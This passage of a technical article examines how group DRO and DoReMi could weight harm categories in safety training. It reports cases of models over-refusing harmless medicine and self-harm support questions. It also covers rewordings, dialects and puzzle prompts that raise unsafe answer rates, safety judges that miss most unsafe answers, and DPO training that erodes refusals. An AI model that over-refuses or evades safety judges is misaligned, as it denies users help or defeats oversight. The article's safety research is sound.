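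They also tried using the losses of the original 7-billion-parameter model as targets. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, this halved GitHub's share of the data, from 0.8% to 0.4%. The model then solved 3.7% of programming problems on the first attempt, down from 4.9%, although its score on school mathematics rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7. These scores are too low to establish which targets are better, but the change in GitHub's share shows that a stronger reference model can reduce a domain's weight.

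This happens because a stronger reference lowers some targets more than others. According to the scaling-law estimates, going from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.058 on GitHub and by 0.129 on Wikipedia. If a model's losses were above both sets of targets, switching to the larger reference would add 0.071 more to Wikipedia's excess loss than to GitHub's at every update. After ten updates with a step size of 1, Wikipedia's weight relative to GitHub's would be about twice what it would have been with the smaller reference.

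Later methods base their predictions on more data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) refits its scaling laws every 1,000 steps using losses from the training run itself, and each fit takes about 12 seconds. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from the mixture weights as well as from model size and data, with an average error of about 0.5% in one test on billion-parameter models. It needs several training runs, probably more when there are more domains, and it recommends the mixture with the lowest average loss, not the lowest worst-group loss. A developer would also have to check whether losses on harm categories follow such smooth curves, since safety sets are small and one change to the model's answering policy could move a category's loss abruptly.

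### Options for safety data

None of these experiments compared reference models for harm categories, so the arguments for each option are based on how the update works. The table uses the same model losses as before, with invented reference losses, to show how much the choice of reference can change the weight on the weapons category in one step.

| Reference | Reference losses (self-harm, weapons, fraud, hate) | New weight on weapons | Harms it is most likely to hide |
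|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the same mixture | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.21 | Those that are rare or badly labelled in the mixture |
| Model before safety training | 1.5, 2.5, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.25 | Almost all, once training is under way |
| Stronger safety-trained model | 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.34 | Those it also handles badly, or that its developer permits |
| Separate model for each category | 0.05, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.34 | Those with too little good data to learn from |
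| Same fixed target for all | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38 | Those for which the target is too lenient |

DoReMi's standard reference is a model trained on the original mixture, which suits data whose groups differ mainly in predictability. It works poorly for a safety set with 50 weapons prompts among 10,000, because the reference will see few of them and may learn them badly. The proxy samples all categories equally, so it could soon reach a lower loss than the reference on weapons, leaving no excess loss there. The categories underrepresented in the original mixture would then be the first to lose weight. Training the reference with stratified sampling would correct the underrepresentation, but not the effect of bad labels.

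A model that has not had safety training usually gives safe answers a low probability, so if it is the reference, the reference loss is high in every category. The model in training will soon have a lower loss than the reference in every category. If the developer counts negative differences between the two losses as zero, the difference is then zero everywhere and the category weights stop changing. If the developer keeps the negative values, the categories where the original model was most dangerous lose weight fastest, because they are the easiest to improve.

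A stronger safety-trained model makes a more demanding baseline, and in the table it restores much of the weight on weapons. However, two models that learned from similar data may share a weakness, such as a failure on requests in an uncommon dialect. The reference model's developer may also allow answers that the new model's developer wants to prevent. The reference model would then have a high loss on the written refusals, and the category would seem to need no further training. Even an equally strict reference model can have a high loss because it would word its refusals differently. The new model's developer also needs the probabilities that the reference model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

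Using a separate model for each category comes closest to minimax regret. It requires a training run per category, and a category with few or badly labelled examples will still get a weak specialist and an easy target. A specialist can also set a target that is too hard. If a model trains only on refusals to self-harm prompts, it can reach a very low loss by refusing everything, including harmless questions about medicines. A general model has to answer those questions, so it may never match the specialist's loss, and the reweighting would keep moving weight from other categories to self-harm. Adding harmless prompts to each specialist's training data would give a fairer target. The specialists also need to be tested on prompts they have not trained on, because a model that has memorised its examples will have almost no loss on them.

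The last option avoids reference models altogether. One target for every category is the same as using raw loss until some category reaches it, so this brings back the problem of unpredictable answers. Different targets are more useful because they let the developer account for severity, which group DRO otherwise ignores. With a target of 0.1 for weapons and 0.3 for the other three, the weight on weapons would rise to 0.42 in one step. A target that is impossible to reach would hold weight on its category indefinitely, as with the random digits. (A developer can also enforce limits of this kind directly, as constraints on training.)

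Setting a stricter target can also compensate for a category's small size. Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $C$ is a tunable constant, because small groups often do much worse on new data than in training. In one of their image experiments, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. If $C$ is 1, the loss increases by 0.1 for a category with 100 prompts and by 0.01 for one with 10,000, which has the same effect as setting a stricter target for the smaller category.

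Developers can combine references by taking the lowest loss that any of them reaches in each category. In the table, combining the mixture-trained model with the stronger one gives targets of 0.05, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the weight on weapons rises to 0.33. The combined reference hides a weakness only if both models share it. MLCommons grades more leniently, using the higher of two models' unsafe rates as the reference rate.

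Developers should audit any reference model category by category, as they do the model in training. If the reference often answers weapons prompts unsafely, its loss on those prompts is not a sensible target, and developers should replace the reference with a stricter model before the first update.

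## Measuring each group's loss

Group DRO moves weight according to one number per group, so carefully defined groups and a strict reference model are of little use if that number doesn't track harm. For pretraining domains, the loss is a close match for the aim, which is to predict text. For harm categories, the aim is safe answers, and a developer can measure this in at least three ways: the log loss on a written safe answer, the loss on preference pairs, or the unsafe rate according to a judge. These measures can rank the same categories differently.

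### Low loss on a stock refusal

In the earlier safety set, every weapons prompt has the same stock refusal, here assumed to be 20 tokens long, while the self-harm prompts have long, individually written answers. Whether the model refuses a weapons prompt depends almost entirely on the first token or two, since the rest of the stock refusal follows nearly automatically. The loss averaged over all 20 tokens can therefore be low even when the loss on those first tokens is high.

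The invented figures below assume that the model gives every token after the first a probability of 0.99 and complies whenever it doesn't open with the refusal.

| | Weapons, training wording | Weapons, reworded | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of written answer | 20 tokens | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Unsafe rate | 1% | 40% | 0% |
| Average loss per token | 0.010 | 0.035 | 1.5 |

The middle figure comes from $(-\log 0.6 - 19 \log 0.99)/20$. The model helps with 40% of the reworded weapons requests and is never unsafe on self-harm, yet its loss on the weapons requests is a small fraction of its loss on self-harm. With raw loss and a step size of 1, each update would multiply the weight of self-harm relative to weapons by more than four.

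Subtracting a good reference model's loss would remove most of the 1.5. But training only measures the loss on prompts in the training set, so the reworded requests would not count. Even if the developer added them, the excess loss would be about 0.025, enough to raise the weight on weapons by 2.5% in one step. Measuring the loss on the opening token alone would give a much clearer signal (0.51 against 0.01), but this works only when all the safe answers open the same way.

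Rewording has effects of this size in real models. *SalamahBench* puts 8,270 harmful prompts into standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter multilingual model, gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the intellectual property prompts in standard Arabic and to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the regional varieties. Its unsafe rate over all prompts rose only from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%. Rewording can also lower the rate. For ALLaM 2, an Arabic model, the unsafe rate on weapons prompts fell from 19.5% in standard Arabic to between 7.4% and 14.3% in the regional varieties. A judge labeled the answers, these rates count "controversial" answers as unsafe, and the benchmark did not measure training loss. Still, a developer who computed losses only on standard Arabic prompts could not have seen either change.

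### When preference loss falls and refusals disappear

With preference pairs, the loss compares two answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs, the loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big)$$

where $h(y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since preference training began, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two changes matters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the refusal's log-probability falls by 2 and the harmful answer's falls by 12, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. The refusal is now only 14% as likely as it was, and the lost probability has gone to answers that are in neither half of the pair.

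Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that some of the probability lost by preferred answers can go to harmful ones. They used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. On the prompts from *SORRY-Bench*, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The effect also appeared with a single prompt and one-word answers, where training OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

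They attribute this to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, so that lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. In safety data, two differently worded refusals would be an example. Filtering out the most similar pairs largely prevented the damage in their experiments.

If preference loss determines the weights, a category can look well learned and lose weight while the log-probability of its preferred answers falls and its refusals disappear. Computing the loss on new pairs might not reveal the problem, because *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of preferred answers also falls on test data. A developer should therefore track that log-probability separately for each category and, if it falls sharply, look at answers the model generates.

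### Judges that err more on some harms

The judged unsafe rate is closest to what the developer cares about, because it comes from answers the model actually writes. It can set the weights even though the model still trains on an ordinary loss. Its weakness is the judge. If the judge catches a share $r_g$ of the unsafe answers in category $g$ and wrongly flags a share $f_g$ of the safe ones, a category with a true unsafe rate of $p_g$ will have a measured rate of

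$$\tilde p_g = r_g\,p_g + f_g\,(1-p_g)$$

on average. An error that is the same everywhere keeps the categories in the right order, provided the judge flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones. Errors that differ between categories can reverse it.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety judges differ a great deal in accuracy. *SalamahBench* compared three judges with human expert labels on 1,440 answers. Qwen3Guard agreed with the human labels on 84.7% of answers, Llama Guard 4 on 65.3% and PolyGuard on 59.0%. A majority vote of all three agreed on only 67.8%, which was worse than using Qwen3Guard alone. On sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 4 caught only 12.1% of the unsafe answers. The true figure may be lower still, because the sample included a larger share of flagged answers than the models normally produce.

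Suppose the true unsafe rate is 10% on sex-related crimes and 4% on fraud. If the judge catches 12.1% of unsafe answers on sex-related crimes and 80% on fraud, with no false alarms, the measured rates are 1.2% and 3.2%, so fraud gains weight even though its true rate is lower. The developer can estimate $r_g$ and $f_g$ from human labels and solve the equation for $p_g$, but because the judge catches so few unsafe answers on sex-related crimes, each percentage point of error in that measured rate becomes about eight points in the corrected rate.

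Other tests show similar gaps. *YouthSafe* (2025), which introduces a competing safety tool for young users, reports that three established tools missed over 84% of unsafe items about self-harm, grooming and mental health, while a fourth, Aegis, missed 25%. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, PolyGuard's verdicts differed from the reference labels on 32.1% of answers about unethical content and 94.6% of those about violence and terrorism. Most other judges' verdicts differed far less often. Models helped produce the labels, and experts audited samples. The benchmark also rewrites requests as puzzles. Two kinds based on acrostics produced the highest rates of unsafe answers from the tested models, but on one of them no judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers.

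Some harms are hard to judge because people and models disagree about what counts as safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models label the same answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On English prompts about overt harms such as violence, alpha for safety was 0.60. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, although the models' labels matched 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of those answers unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice, while the other models mostly labeled them safe.

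So whether advice is the worst category or one of the best could depend on which judge the developer picks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results show inconsistency but can't show which judge is right. Sometimes no suitable judge exists. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and medical advice in which guard models, which are built to flag unsafe content, could score only the self-harm answers because they had no category for nuanced medical advice.

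PolyGuard did worst on violence in the Chinese test, so a developer can't assume that judges are reliable on violence and unreliable on advice. The developer has to check the chosen judge against human labels in each category, using prompts in the same language and style as those that will set the weights.

### Five examples per category

Even a perfect measure of loss gives noisy estimates when it is computed from very few examples. A batch of 64 prompts spread over 14 categories averages 4.6 prompts per category, and with random draws about 12% of batches will miss at least one category. DoReMi's pretraining batches gave much less noisy estimates, with about 23 examples per domain and up to 1,024 tokens per example.

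An unsafe rate measured from five answers per category is almost useless, because it can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If every category has a true rate of 5%, about 97% of batches will show at least one category at 20% or more. An audit can also single out a category by chance, but here this happens at every training step.

Losses carry more information per example, but they have the same problem. If the average loss on an answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the mean of five answers has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.22$. Among 14 equally well-protected categories, the one with the highest measured loss will typically appear about 0.38 worse than it is.

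These errors don't simply cancel, because the weights depend on the running total of the losses. With two identical categories, a step size of 1 and no uniform share, chance alone would give one category more than 20 times the weight of the other after 100 steps in about a third of runs. With a step size of 0.1, the errors that produce a ratio of 20 would produce a ratio of only about 1.35. In real training, the category with more weight would also improve, which would reduce its weight somewhat.

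A real difference in loss eventually exceeds the noise, but this can take many steps. If one category's loss is truly 0.05 higher than another's, the accumulated difference takes about 40 steps to equal the typical noise and about 160 to reach twice that level. Short safety runs may not last much longer than 160 steps. EXP3 would need even more steps because it observes only one group at a time.

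### The bias from clipping

Clipping adds an error that averaging over more tokens does not remove. In DoReMi, Xie and colleagues set each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative, before averaging, because their optimiser requires a non-negative loss. Tokens where the model does worse than the reference still count in full, but tokens where it does better no longer offset them.

The size of this effect is easy to derive. What follows is a derivation under a simple assumption, not a published result. Suppose the token-level excess loss $X$ in a group is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, so the model is exactly as good as the reference on average. After clipping, the average is

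$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,0)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the clipped average is about 0.20, so the group appears to have a shortfall when it has none. The next table gives the clipped average for other means and standard deviations.

| Group | True mean excess | Standard deviation | Clipped average |
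|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, no shortfall | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Consistent, real shortfall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Variable, no shortfall | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Variable, better than the reference | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Only one group is behind the reference, and it ranks third of four. With a step size of 1, and if nothing else changed, the variable group with no shortfall would gain about five times the weight of the consistent group with no shortfall within ten steps. Larger batches would not help, because clipping happens before averaging.

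Real token losses are not normally distributed, so the numbers would change, but some upward bias remains whenever some differences are positive and others negative. In safety data, this bias would probably favour categories with long, varied answers over those with stock refusals. The bias of 0.20 is eight times the excess loss of 0.025 from the reworded weapons prompts.

Averaging over the group before clipping removes most of the bias. With 1,000 independent tokens, the clipped average for the variable group with no shortfall falls from 0.20 to about 0.006. Another option is to skip the clipping and add the same constant to every group's average excess loss, so that all of them are non-negative, as the optimiser requires. Adding the constant doesn't change the weights. Without clipping, a group whose loss has fallen below its reference can also lose weight, which is only desirable if the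 reference is good.

### Good training loss, poor protection

The problems so far all concern whether the loss is accurate for the training prompts. Even an accurate loss can mislead, because the model may have memorised those prompts.

Sagawa and colleagues saw this problem in their MultiNLI models and found a more severe case in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. After full training, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training data and 41.1% on the test data. Ordinary training had the same worst-group test accuracy.

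Stopping early raised the worst-group test accuracy of group DRO to 88.3%, although its worst-group training accuracy was lower, at 85.1%. Average test accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. A strong penalty on large parameters, which also prevents memorisation, gave a worst-group test accuracy of 86.7%. Neither measure worked without group DRO. With ordinary training, early stopping gave a worst-group accuracy of 25.0%, because the model could no longer fit all the training data and fit the small group poorly. Group DRO was useful because, under that limit, training had to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another.

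What happened with the blond men could also happen with a safety set that has 50 weapons prompts. The model would memorise the 50 answers, and the loss on weapons would drop to nearly zero. The reweighting would then shift weight away from weapons first, even though the model is most likely to fail on new prompts in that category.

To compensate for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a correction of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples. The square root reflects how the gap between training and test results generally shrinks as the sample grows. Together with the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group test accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose smallest group has 56 examples. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of $C$ on Waterbirds was 2. At 4 the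 correction was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

The correction constantly pushes weight towards rare harms. With $C = 1$, it adds 0.141 to the loss of a category with 50 prompts and 0.014 to the loss of one with 5,000. The weights settle only when the training loss on the rare category is about 0.13 lower than on the common one. If the model has memorised both categories, the losses cannot differ by that much, so the rare category's relative weight keeps growing by about 14% per step. That category would end up with nearly all the weight, even though the model has already memorised its answers. The correction therefore still needs something to prevent memorisation.

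It also depends on not counting near-duplicates as separate examples. If 50 prompts are five requests worded ten ways each, the appropriate $n_g$ is closer to five.

### A probe that covers too little

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guard models on 2,000 harmless examples and found that this damaged their safety behaviour. To prevent the damage, they added a penalty during fine-tuning for changes in how the model internally represents a small set of probe prompts. Like group DRO, this penalty can only protect what it measures, so probes with thin coverage might leave a gap, though the evidence for such a gap is very weak.

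For WildGuard, a guard model, the attack success rate over all test prompts was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. On physical harm, it was 0% both originally and after plain fine-tuning, but 10% with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues attribute this increase to limited coverage, because the probe had only 38 different harmful prompts from five main categories.

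That explanation is plausible, but the rise may come from a single prompt. The rates in that category and several others move in steps of ten points, which suggests about ten prompts in each. With ten prompts, the 95% interval is 1.8% to 40% for one failure and 0% to 28% for none. The table covers 22 categories, so one small reversal is not surprising. The probe did include prompts about improvised weapons and poisoning, which are close to physical harm. Testing a probe with more physical-harm prompts on a larger test set would show whether coverage was the cause.

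### Getting a usable number

The most useful change is to set the category weights from held-out prompts. Every few hundred steps, a developer could pause training, measure the model on 100 held-out prompts per category and update the weights. This would catch memorisation and, with the spread assumed earlier, cut the standard error of each category's loss from 0.22 to 0.05. The held-out prompts should include rewordings, dialects and longer scenarios. If the developer uses a judge, each measurement would require 1,400 generated answers for 14 categories, with people checking a sample from each category.

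These prompts can't also serve as the final test, because the weights will have adapted to them. Each category therefore needs one set of prompts for training, another for setting the weights and a third for the final test.

Where held-out measurement takes too much compute, a running average of each category's loss keeps one odd batch from sharply changing the category weights. If each new batch counts for 5% of the average, the noise falls by a factor of about six, but the average lags behind the model by roughly 20 steps. Errors can still accumulate over many updates, so the developer also needs to use a smaller step size or update the weights less often.

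A minimum group size keeps the weights from depending on a handful of prompts. Estimating an unsafe rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 independent prompts. A developer could merge smaller categories for weighting, but this can hide the harms that most need attention. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes this trade-off for a safety classifier that combines the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven classes so that each has enough training examples. Self-harm remains a separate class because its signals don't combine cleanly with any other hazard, but it has little to train on because public data is sparse. For such a category, it would be safer to collect more prompts and use a fixed weight that does not depend on its measured loss until there are enough.

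## Setting pretraining domain weights with DoReMi

The best-known use of group DRO in language modelling is DoReMi, which trains two small models to choose the mix of training text for a large one. Its first results were impressive, but later experiments cast doubt on whether its weights reliably beat sampling equally from every domain.

### Three training runs

In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied DoReMi to The Pile's 22 domains in three stages:

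1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on The Pile's default weights.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with the group DRO update, using the reference model's losses as the baseline, and average the domain weights over the run.
3. Draw a new training set with the averaged weights, and train an 8-billion-parameter main model on it in the ordinary way.

Each run lasted 200,000 steps and used about 105 billion tokens. Only the 22 averaged domain weights carry over to the main run, which uses no reference model and keeps those weights fixed. The two small runs together took 8% as much compute as the main one.

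For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on the default weights. They tested both models on five sets of questions, with one worked example before each question, and counted only exact matches as correct. Average accuracy was 20.0% with the default weights and 26.6% with DoReMi's, a gain of 6.5 points before rounding. The gains on individual sets ranged from 2.4 points on WebQuestions to 10.3 on TriviaQA.

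The DoReMi model reached the baseline's final accuracy after about 75,000 steps, which is 2.6 times faster if the small runs are left out. With them included, DoReMi needed about 46% of the baseline's compute to reach that accuracy, which makes it about 2.2 times faster.

The main model also had a lower loss on all 22 domains than with the default weights. The average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40 and the worst-domain loss from 1.71 to 1.46. Changing the weights lowered the average loss by about as much as going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters with the default weights (0.24 compared with 0.23).

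The baseline's losses on the 22 domains are oddly similar, all between 1.58 and 1.71, and it isn't clear why. Code is usually much easier to predict than web text, as in Xia and colleagues' estimates for LLaMA 2. If the evaluation somehow blended the domains, the 22 improvements would be closer to one improvement counted 22 times.

### How a domain can improve with less data

The table shows the weights of nine of the 22 domains. The last column comes from a second run with a larger proxy.

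| Domain | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.112 | 0.606 | 0.120 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.329 |
| Wikipedia | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| GitHub | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| StackExchange | 0.093 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.146 |
| PubMed Central | 0.107 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
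| ArXiv | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.038 |

With the 280M-parameter proxy model, Pile-CC grew from a ninth of the mixture to three fifths, and 13 domains lost weight. ArXiv shrank from about 11 billion tokens to about 0.4 billion, yet the main model's loss on it fell from 1.64 to 1.38.

Xie and colleagues suggest that training can use less data from two kinds of domain with little harm to performance. Very predictable text takes few examples to learn. Very random text also needs few, because an untrained model already spreads its probability evenly, which is the best it can do on such text. Training can then use more examples from the domains in between.

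They illustrate this with a model that learns how often three tokens occur in each domain. It starts by assuming that all three are equally common, and gives this assumption as much influence as one observed token. After $n$ tokens from a domain, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2}$$

where $H$ measures how random the domain is and $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the starting assumption and the true frequencies. Here is what the formula gives for a budget of 30 tokens:

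| Domain | True frequencies | Error with 10 tokens each | New number of tokens | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0055 | 11 | 0.0046 |
| In between | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0397 | 19 | 0.0224 |
| Random | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.0551 | 0 | 0 |

The model improves on the random domain even after losing all of that domain's data, because its starting assumption was exactly right and a small sample could only move it away from that assumption.

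This can't explain ArXiv, though, because scientific papers are far from random and an untrained model predicts them badly. A likelier explanation, which Xie and colleagues also mention, is that the model learns things it needs for ArXiv, such as grammar and general vocabulary, from other domains. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this when they mixed books with web pages from C4. Once books passed a certain share of the mix, adding more made the model worse at predicting books.

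### Larger proxies and worse weights

Using a small model to choose domain weights for a large one only makes sense if weights that work well for one model size also work well for another. Xie and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models with domain weights from proxy models of four sizes.

| Proxy | Average accuracy of 8B model | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
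| None (default weights) | 20.0% | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70M | 21.1% | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150M | 22.5% | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280M | 26.6% | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1B | 22.4% | 1.54 | 1.58 |

The weights from all four proxies gave higher average accuracy than the default weights and lower loss on every domain, so the benefit doesn't depend on one proxy size. But the well-known 6.5-point accuracy gain is the largest of the four, and the others are between 1.1 and 2.5 points. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the models trained with the 70M and 1B proxies' weights did worse than the baseline.

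The 1B proxy's weights were much less useful than the 280M proxy's, even though the 1B proxy is closer in size to the main model and takes more than three times as much compute to train. Reaching the 1B proxy's mixture would mean moving 57% of the total weight when starting from the 280M proxy's mixture, but only 31% when starting from The Pile's default.

The two sets of weights seem less alike than Xie and colleagues suggest, who describe them as similar apart from which collection of web pages has the most weight. The two web collections together have 71% of the weight in one mixture and 45% in the other, and PubMed Abstracts loses most of its weight in one and gains weight in the other.

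Xie and colleagues suspect that group DRO trains larger proxies badly because it uses loss scaling. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* gives this some support, since its method reached a lower validation loss with resampling than with loss scaling. Xie and colleagues also suggest that the update may be able to converge to several different mixtures. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since there is only one result per proxy size.

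Testing weights on small models first may not identify the best weights for a large model. On the GLaM collection, the second round of DoReMi gave slightly worse weights than the first for 280M models but better ones for 8-billion-parameter models. Short runs can also mislead. In *Harnessing the Potential*, the ranking of some domains reversed when the amount of training data grew tenfold.

### Does DoReMi beat equal sampling?

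On The Pile, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with weights that people had chosen by rule of thumb. Stratified sampling, which gives every domain equal weight, is simpler than DoReMi and needs no extra training runs. On GLaM, where they used equal weights as the baseline, the first round of DoReMi only matched it.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison more widely, training 160-million-parameter models on all seven domains of SlimPajama, a cleaned pretraining collection, and on five smaller combinations of those domains. The table gives average test perplexity with stratified sampling and the change from using DoReMi or their own method, Aioli. Negative changes are improvements.

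| Domains | Stratified sampling | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi beat equal sampling in three of six cases and lost to it in the other three. Its wins lowered perplexity by less than 2%, while two of its losses raised it by around 15%. Skill-It, one of four other approaches compared, won five cases. Aioli was the only method to win all six, but never by much more than 1%, so equal sampling is evidently hard to beat by a useful margin.

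DoReMi's results also changed a lot with the length of its two small runs. When Chen and colleagues made each of them a quarter as long as the final run, DoReMi's gap behind stratified sampling shrank from 6.9 to 1.2 points on CommonCrawl, GitHub and Wikipedia, but grew from 0.7 to 2.3 points on the full collection.

There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. First, the models with two or three domains were trained on only about 82 million tokens, over a thousand times fewer than each of Xie and colleagues' models, and DoReMi's weights are least settled early in training. Second, group DRO is not designed to improve average perplexity, which gives extra influence to domains that are hard to predict. A rise of 0.1 in loss adds 0.8 to a perplexity of 8 but 6.7 to a perplexity of 64. A mixture could therefore have a worse average perplexity while helping the worst-off domain.

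That second defence is limited, because the case for DoReMi has always rested largely on average accuracy. The comparison matters to anyone who wants a better general-purpose model, but we still lack a test of how well DoReMi protects the worst domain.

### What the weight update leaves out

Chen and colleagues explain the uneven results with a simple model of how training on one group affects the others. Over a short stretch of training, they write the new loss on group $i$ as

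$$L_i^{\text{new}} = L_i - \sum_j A_{ij}\, q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the weight on group $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much that weight lowers the loss on group $i$. To reduce the total loss over all groups, weight should move towards whichever group does the most good overall:

$$q_j^{\text{new}} \propto q_j \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i A_{ij}\Big)$$

DoReMi's update has the same form but replaces the sum with the excess loss of group $j$. The two updates agree only if training on a group helps that group by an amount proportional to its excess loss and has no effect on the others.

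To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues trained models for 2,000 steps, continued for another 100 steps with many different mixtures, and estimated the effects from the results. These are the figures for one run on ArXiv and StackExchange:

| | Weight on ArXiv | Weight on StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ArXiv loss | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| Fall in StackExchange loss | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Total | 0.274 | 0.282 |
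| Estimate with cross-group effects left out | 0.284 | 0.238 |

Training on StackExchange helps slightly more in total, because it improves the model on ArXiv more than training on ArXiv improves it on StackExchange. Without these cross-group effects, ArXiv ranks higher and gets the weight instead. The same reversal happened with GitHub and C4, where training on GitHub made the model slightly worse on C4.

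This flaw explains only part of the results. Across methods and data sets, the accuracy of a method's implied effects accounted for about half of the variation in how it compared with stratified sampling. DoGE, another method, does estimate cross-group effects, but it beat stratified sampling in only one of six settings. The effects also change during training. In one run, GitHub helped more than C4 after 2,000 steps and slightly less after 4,000. Fixed, averaged weights can't adapt to such a change.

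The goals also differ, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula evaluates DoReMi by the total loss, whereas group DRO aims to lower the worst group's loss. The worst group's row of the table, rather than the totals, shows which training data lowers that loss fastest. ArXiv text lowers the ArXiv loss four times as much as StackExchange text does, so DoReMi is right to give ArXiv more weight if it is the worst domain.

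During the main run, Aioli estimates how training on each domain affects the loss on every domain. For part of each round, it trains mostly on one domain at a time, records how all the losses change, and uses those changes to update the weights. This requires no extra training runs, but it does require measuring all the losses repeatedly.

### If refusals for fraud carry over to weapons

Harm categories could influence each other more strongly than text domains do, since a model that learns to refuse requests for help with fraud may become more likely to refuse other harmful requests. Suppose a safety set has thousands of varied fraud prompts but only 50 weapons prompts, which the model has nearly memorised. More training on those 50 would teach it little about new weapons requests. The effects on held-out prompts might look like these invented figures:

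| | All weight on fraud | All weight on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in fraud loss | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Fall in weapons loss | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If the loss is 0.9 on weapons and 0.4 on fraud, one update with a step size of 1 raises the weight on weapons from 0.50 to 0.62. The weapons loss then falls by 0.088 per round, compared with 0.100 at the original weight. As later updates push the weight on weapons towards 1, this decrease shrinks to 0.05. Giving fraud three quarters of the weight would lower the weapons loss by 0.125 per round. The extra weight on weapons leaves both categories less well protected.

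When training on fraud lowers the weapons loss, weapons gains weight more slowly, so the update partly reflects transfer. But the update adds no weight to fraud for that improvement, so fraud's weight keeps falling as long as weapons has the higher loss.

None of this matters much if training on a category directly lowers its loss more than training on another category does, as it did in the pretraining examples. There, a domain's own text lowered its loss at least four times as much as the other domain's text did. If the same holds for weapons and fraud, extra weight on weapons is still the best way to lower the weapons loss. That probably depends on how many varied prompts the weaker category has, which is another reason to collect more prompts before increasing the weight.

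Transfer between categories can also do harm. A model trained heavily on short refusals to weapons requests might start refusing people who say they are hurting themselves and need a supportive answer. DoReMi's update would raise the weight on self-harm data only after the self-harm loss had risen.

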